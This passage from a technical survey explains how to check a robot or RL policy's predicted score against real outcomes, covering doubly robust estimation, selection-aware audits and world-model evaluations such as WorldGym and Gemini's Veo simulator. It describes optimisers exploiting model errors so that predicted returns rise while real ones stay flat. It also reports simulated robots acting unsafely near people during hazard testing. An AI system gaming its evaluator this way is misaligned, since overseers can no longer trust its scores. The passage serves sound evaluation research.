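Agreement rose, whereas over-optimisation would have lowered it. It rose possibly because a more skilful policy makes fewer borderline attempts, which are the hardest to predict and judge. Fifty rounds may also have been too few for the policy to find the remaining errors.

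Researchers can also separate the two errors by holding one part fixed. For each Atari game, *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) used the same reward predictor with every world model it compared, so that differences between the resulting policies would reflect the dynamics. RENEW also separates the errors, because its judges compare realism rather than success.

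## How can one check a policy's predicted score before relying on it?

A team can check a predicted score by running the policy in the real environment, by rescoring it in a model the optimiser never used, or by correcting the prediction with logged data. The check has to cover the policies the optimiser picks, because a model that is accurate on randomly chosen policies can still be badly wrong about those. The team also has to repeat the check when the model or the policy changes.

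### The gap between predicted and real return

The simplest check is to track the return gap during optimisation:

gap = J(π, p̂) − J(π, p)

The team periodically runs the current policy in the real environment and compares its average return with the model's prediction. How the gap changes over time matters more than its size. If the model scores every policy 20 points too low, the gap stays constant and the ranking is still right. If the predicted return keeps rising while the real return stays flat, the optimiser has probably started to exploit the model's errors.

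A few real runs measure the gap only roughly. With 30 runs and a success rate near 50%, the standard error is 9 percentage points. If the team uses 30-run results to pick the best of five equally good policies, the winner's measured rate will be about 11 points too high on average. This is the optimiser's curse again, caused here by chance variation in the real trials instead of model error. The final figure therefore has to come from fresh runs of the chosen policy.

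Even an exact gap doesn't show how much better another policy would have been. If π is the chosen policy and π* the best one, then

shortfall of π ≤ (amount by which the model underrates π*) + (amount by which it overrates π)

The gap measures only the second part. The arm that always reaches for the cup from above has a gap of zero if the model correctly predicts its 50% success rate, even though the side route would work 80% of the time. Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, give a measured example from a search for good settings of a machine-learning program. The model predicted a score of 0.43 for its choice, but the actual score was 0.34. That gap was 22% of the range of possible scores, while the choice scored 38% of the range below the best settings.

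### Scoring with a second model

A team without real trials can split its records in two, optimise a policy against a model fitted to one half, and score that policy in a model fitted to the other. Suppose 100 policies are equally good and both models' scores have errors with a standard deviation of 1. The policy that scores highest in the first model scores about 2.5 too high there. If the second model's errors are independent of the first's, its score for that policy is right on average.

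In practice the two models' errors are rarely independent. If their correlation is 0.6, the second model overrates the winner by 0.6 × 2.5, or 1.5. Two models fitted to halves of the same log share errors about anything the log leaves out, as the networks in an ensemble do.

The second model's scores also become biased if the team keeps using them to choose between policies. If the team scores 50 versions of a policy in this held-out model and keeps the best, it is optimising against that model too, and needs a third model for an unbiased score.

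### Correcting the model with logged data

*Doubly robust* evaluation starts from the model's prediction and uses logged rewards to correct it. For a single decision, each record gives the estimate

V̂(s) + w·[r − Q̂(s, a)]

Here V̂(s) is the value the model predicts for the new policy in state s, Q̂(s, a) is the reward it predicts for the logged action a, and r is the observed reward. The weight w is the probability of the logged action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, as in importance weighting.

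Suppose the old policy reached for the cup from above half the time and from the side half the time, and the new policy always reaches from the side. The model predicts that this works 90% of the time. In 100 logged attempts, the arm reached from the side 50 times and succeeded 40 times. Those attempts have a weight of 2 and the others a weight of 0, so the average correction is

2 × [40 × (1 − 0.9) + 10 × (0 − 0.9)] / 100 = −0.1

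and the estimate is 0.8, which matches the log. Importance weighting alone gives 0.8 as well, but over repeated samples its variance is about three times as large. The model removes much of the noise even though its own prediction is wrong.

Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, extended the method to sequences of decisions. The program works backwards from the end of each logged run:

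Dₜ = V̂(sₜ) + wₜ·[rₜ + γDₜ₊₁ − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ)]

with D set to 0 after the last step. The average of D₁ over the runs is an unbiased estimate of the new policy's return, however poor the model is, under three conditions. The old policy's probabilities must be known, it must have had some chance of taking every action the new one might take, and neither the new policy nor the model may depend on the records used for the correction. The last condition means keeping some data aside, although the policy and the model can share the rest.

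The name "doubly robust" comes from cases where the old policy's probabilities are unknown and the team has to estimate them as well as the model. With enough data, the estimated score is then correct if either the probabilities or the model is right.

The method fails when coverage is poor, sometimes without any visible sign. If the old policy never reached from the side, every weight in the example is 0 and the estimate equals the model's 0.9, with no scatter. The log contains no evidence about that prediction, yet the matching estimate seems to confirm it. If the old policy reached from the side 1% of the time, there is a 37% chance that 100 attempts include no side reaches. If they include exactly one, its weight is 100, and the estimate is 1.0 if that attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed.

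The variance can still grow exponentially with the length of the run, as with importance weighting. Jiang and Li point out that even a perfect Q̂ doesn't prevent this when the environment is random. They also prove that in some settings no unbiased method can achieve lower variance without further assumptions. The method is of little use for a robot policy that outputs precise motor commands, because the log will almost never contain the same commands.

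A related method replaces the weights with a few real trials. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) run a policy in many simulated scenes and in a small number of matching real ones, then use the matched pairs to correct the simulator's average. Suppose the policy succeeds in 70% of 1,000 simulated scenes. In 50 scenes also set up for real, the simulated and real results match except in seven, where the policy succeeds only in simulation. Seven of 50 is 14%, so the corrected estimate is 70% − 14%, or 56%. This is about as precise as an estimate from 94 real trials alone. The simulator saves more real trials when its results match the real ones more often.

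### When may a model replace real tests?

Ma and Zhao give the most complete answer so far, for searches that pick one candidate from many, such as a material, a molecule or a network design. They start with the usual measure of a model's accuracy:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average)

R² equals 1 for a perfect model, but a model with an R² near 1 can still lead to the worst possible choice. Suppose half of 10,000 candidates are worth 1 and half are worth 0. A model scores all of them correctly except for one worthless candidate, which it scores at 1.1. Its R² is 0.9995, yet the worthless candidate ranks first. Conversely, a model that multiplies every true value by ten has a very low R² but always ranks the best candidate first. To choose well, the team needs a model that correctly orders candidates whose true values differ by more than the team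 can tolerate.

Searching more candidates makes the problem worse. Ma and Zhao prove that screening N candidates inflates the winner's score by at most 2σ√(ln N) on average, provided the errors average zero and their tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with scale σ. When the candidates are equally good and the errors are independent and normal, the inflation grows at the rate √(ln N). In that case, going from 100 candidates to 10,000 raises the average inflation from about 2.5σ to about 3.9σ.

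Their remedy is to use the model's predictions freely for proposals, such as what to test next or what to train on, but to use only real evaluations to rule candidates out, decide when to stop and report the final value. A bad model can then waste real evaluations, but it can't make these conclusions less reliable.

A policy can be trained on imagined rollouts, but its final score must come from real runs. Suppose a program compares two candidates and counts its model's predictions as measurements, but the model ranks the two in the wrong order. Each added prediction shrinks the program's error bars because it is treated as new data. The program soon certifies the worse candidate without a single real evaluation. The same thing can happen with policies if a program averages imagined and real returns together.

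### Testing the candidates that the model picks

Suppose a model badly overrates 1% of candidates. In a test on randomly chosen candidates, it would appear 99% reliable. But if overrated candidates always get the highest predicted scores, the top-scoring candidate will be overrated in any pool that contains one. A pool of 100 random candidates contains none with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the top scorer is overrated about 63% of the time. In general the chance is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, where p is the overrated share and N is the size of the pool.

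Measuring how often a model overrates random candidates doesn't show how often it will overrate the winner, because overrated candidates with low predicted scores never win. Ma and Zhao fitted two linear models with the same method on the same task, and each overrated about 25% of random candidates. When the models picked winners from pools of 1,000, one never picked an overrated candidate and the other always did.

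A team can check the predicted scores of the policies its model selects with a *selection-aware audit*. The team draws a pool of candidate policies, lets the model pick a winner, evaluates only the winner in the real environment, and repeats with new pools. If no winner turns out to be overrated, about 300 real evaluations are enough to show with 95% confidence that at most 1% of winners are overrated. Testing random candidates instead would take about 30,000 evaluations to guarantee the same for pools of 100, because the team would have to show that at most 0.01% of all candidates are overrated.

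A smaller audit sets a floor that most future winners should meet. In one version, the team evaluates the winner from each of 120 pools of 100 candidates and uses the 12th-lowest value as the floor. With 95% confidence, at most 20% of future winners will fall below it. A standard statistical method that sets its error margins on random candidates had the same 20% target and used the same number of evaluations, but in the worst case 99% of winners fell below its floor.

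### The tests on 432 models

Ma and Zhao tested these ideas on three tasks where they knew the true value of every candidate. Two were choices of settings for machine-learning programs, with 1,152 and 576 options, and the third was a choice among 15,625 neural network designs. They fitted 432 models, half of them only to candidates from the worse half of the range. For each model they measured how far its pick from a pool of 100 fell short of the best in the pool, and how well three checks tracked this shortfall. The selection-aware check was how often one fresh random candidate clearly beat the model's pick from another pool. These are the rank correlations:

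| Task | Training data | Selection-aware check | Wrongly ordered random pairs | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,152 settings | Whole range | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| 1,152 settings | Worse half | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| 576 settings | Whole range | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| 576 settings | Worse half | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Network designs | Whole range | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| Network designs | Worse half | 0.97 | 0.56 | 0.33 |

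The figures in the third column are high partly because, with enough evaluations, this check nearly measures the shortfall itself. With a realistic 120 rounds of two real evaluations each, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.94, still better than R² in every row.

Using a model can save many real evaluations. Finding a network design in the top 1% by random draws takes 100 real evaluations on average. The model's pick from a pool of 100 was in the top 1% about a quarter of the time, so finding one took about four evaluations on average, 25 times fewer. Counting the 200 evaluations used to train the model and the 120 used to audit it, the saving is 14-fold for a team that wants 100 such designs and disappears for a team that wants fewer than about four. The saving would also be smaller compared with a better search method than random draws.

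There is no such saving when the goal is to prove which option on a fixed list is best and the options share no known structure, because each option then needs its own real evaluations. On the task with 1,152 settings and noisy evaluations, certifying that a choice was within 5% of the best took about 480,000 evaluations. A search that recommended a good choice without a guarantee used 340.

The theory covers choosing among finished policies, where each real run counts as one evaluation. Ma and Zhao leave open the case of training a policy further inside a model, where one error affects every later decision.

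### How well do world models rank robot policies?

Several groups now use video world models to score finished robot policies, usually with a vision-language model as judge. The best-known test is by Quevedo, Sharma and colleagues, in *WorldGym*. They started each imagined run from an image of a real scene and compared three policies on 17 tasks, with ten real trials per task:

| Policy | Real success rate | Success rate in the model |
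|---|---|---|
| RT-1-X | 18.5% | 15.5% |
| Octo | 20.0% | 23.8% |
| OpenVLA | 70.6% | 67.4% |

*WorldGym* reports a correlation of 0.78 between real and predicted success across individual tasks. The predictions also put the three policies in the right order, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because only OpenVLA clearly differs from the other two. In the real trials, RT-1-X and Octo differ by 1.5 points, with a standard error of about four.

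Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team (2025) ran a larger test in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*. They adapted the video generator Veo 2 to predict what a two-armed robot's four cameras would show, and checked its predictions against more than 1,600 real trials. The adapted model accurately ranked eight versions of a policy on five familiar tasks. The team then changed the scenes by adding soft toys, coloured cloths or unfamiliar objects to pick up. For the best policy, the correlation between predicted and real success across these changes was 0.86, and the model correctly predicted that unfamiliar objects would reduce success the most.

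The predicted success rates were lower than the real ones throughout. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), which compared three policies with only five real runs per task, found the opposite error in two world models, which made the tasks too easy. A team therefore can't assume that a policy will do at least as well in reality as a world model predicts.

The Gemini team's episodes lasted only eight seconds, and people judged the generated videos. An automatic judge adds its own errors. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), the judge assessed 48 real recordings, half of which showed failures. It counted six of the 24 failures as successes and made no other mistakes. If a judge passes a quarter of failures, policies that really succeed 10% and 70% of the time would score about 33% and 78%, so their ranking would be correct but the weaker policy's score would be about three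 times its real success rate.

*Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models* reports a correlation of 0.989 between the predicted scores of eight policies and a leaderboard based on real robots.

World models can also help find dangerous behaviour. The Gemini Robotics Team generated hazardous scenes and looked for unsafe actions. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand, and when told to close a laptop, it closed the lid on a pair of scissors. Both happened again when the team recreated the scenes with real props. Some model error is acceptable here because a false alarm leads to only one unnecessary real check, but the search can't find a danger that the model fails to simulate.

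### Why a good ranking does not make optimisation safe

A correlation between predicted and real scores describes only the policies that were tested. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) proposes agreement with real outcomes as the main measure of a world model used for evaluation, and defines that agreement over a given set of policies. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that reaches new states or exploits an error in the simulator.

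An early version of the WorldGym work shows how badly this can go. Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, scored OpenVLA on the simulated tasks of LIBERO, then added random noise to its actions so that it behaved unlike anything in the training data. The first row averages their results for the four LIBERO suites:

| Policy | Success rate in LIBERO | Success rate in the world model |
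|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 67% | 42% |
| With noise of 0.1 | 9% | 50% |
| With noise of 0.2 | 6% | 28% |
| With noise of 0.5 | 0% | 12% |

Quevedo and colleagues note that the model ranked the three noisy policies correctly. But it scored the least noisy one above the original, which actually succeeded seven times as often. The 50% figure has a standard error of 15 points, so the reversal could be chance, but the model's scores clearly failed to show a drop of nearly 60 points in real success. Their judge rarely marked failures as successes in real recordings, so most of the false successes probably came from the generated video.

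An optimiser is more likely than random noise to produce policies that exploit the model's errors. Suppose a model greatly overrates one policy in 10,000. A test with eight policies has less than a 0.1% chance of including one, so the ranking will look excellent. A search that compares 100,000 independent policies will almost certainly find one. A good ranking therefore offers little protection. Ariq and Ahmad's cheetah model ranked 45 finished policies almost perfectly, but policies got worse when they trained in it.

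For the same reason, a check stops being reliable when the model or the search changes. Refitting the model gives it new errors, and as the two linear models showed, even the same method on the same task can produce one safe model and one dangerous one. Changing the policy, or how the team generates candidates, moves the search to places the check didn't cover. Ma and Zhao measured the effect of changing the candidates by mixing more weak designs into the pools. Their floors were supposed to fail for at most 20% of winners, but the worst floor failed for 22% after a shift of about 20% in the mix, and for 27% after a shift of 39%. A new audit of 120 evaluations brought all 48 floors they tested back within the limit.

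That decline was gradual because the added designs were weak and seldom won. Training a policy inside the model instead moves the candidates towards whatever the model scores highly, so the team then has to test the trained policy itself. *World-Gymnast* (2026), which trains robot policies in a world model, tests them on AutoEval, a pair of real robot stations where a second policy, rather than a person, resets the scene after each trial.
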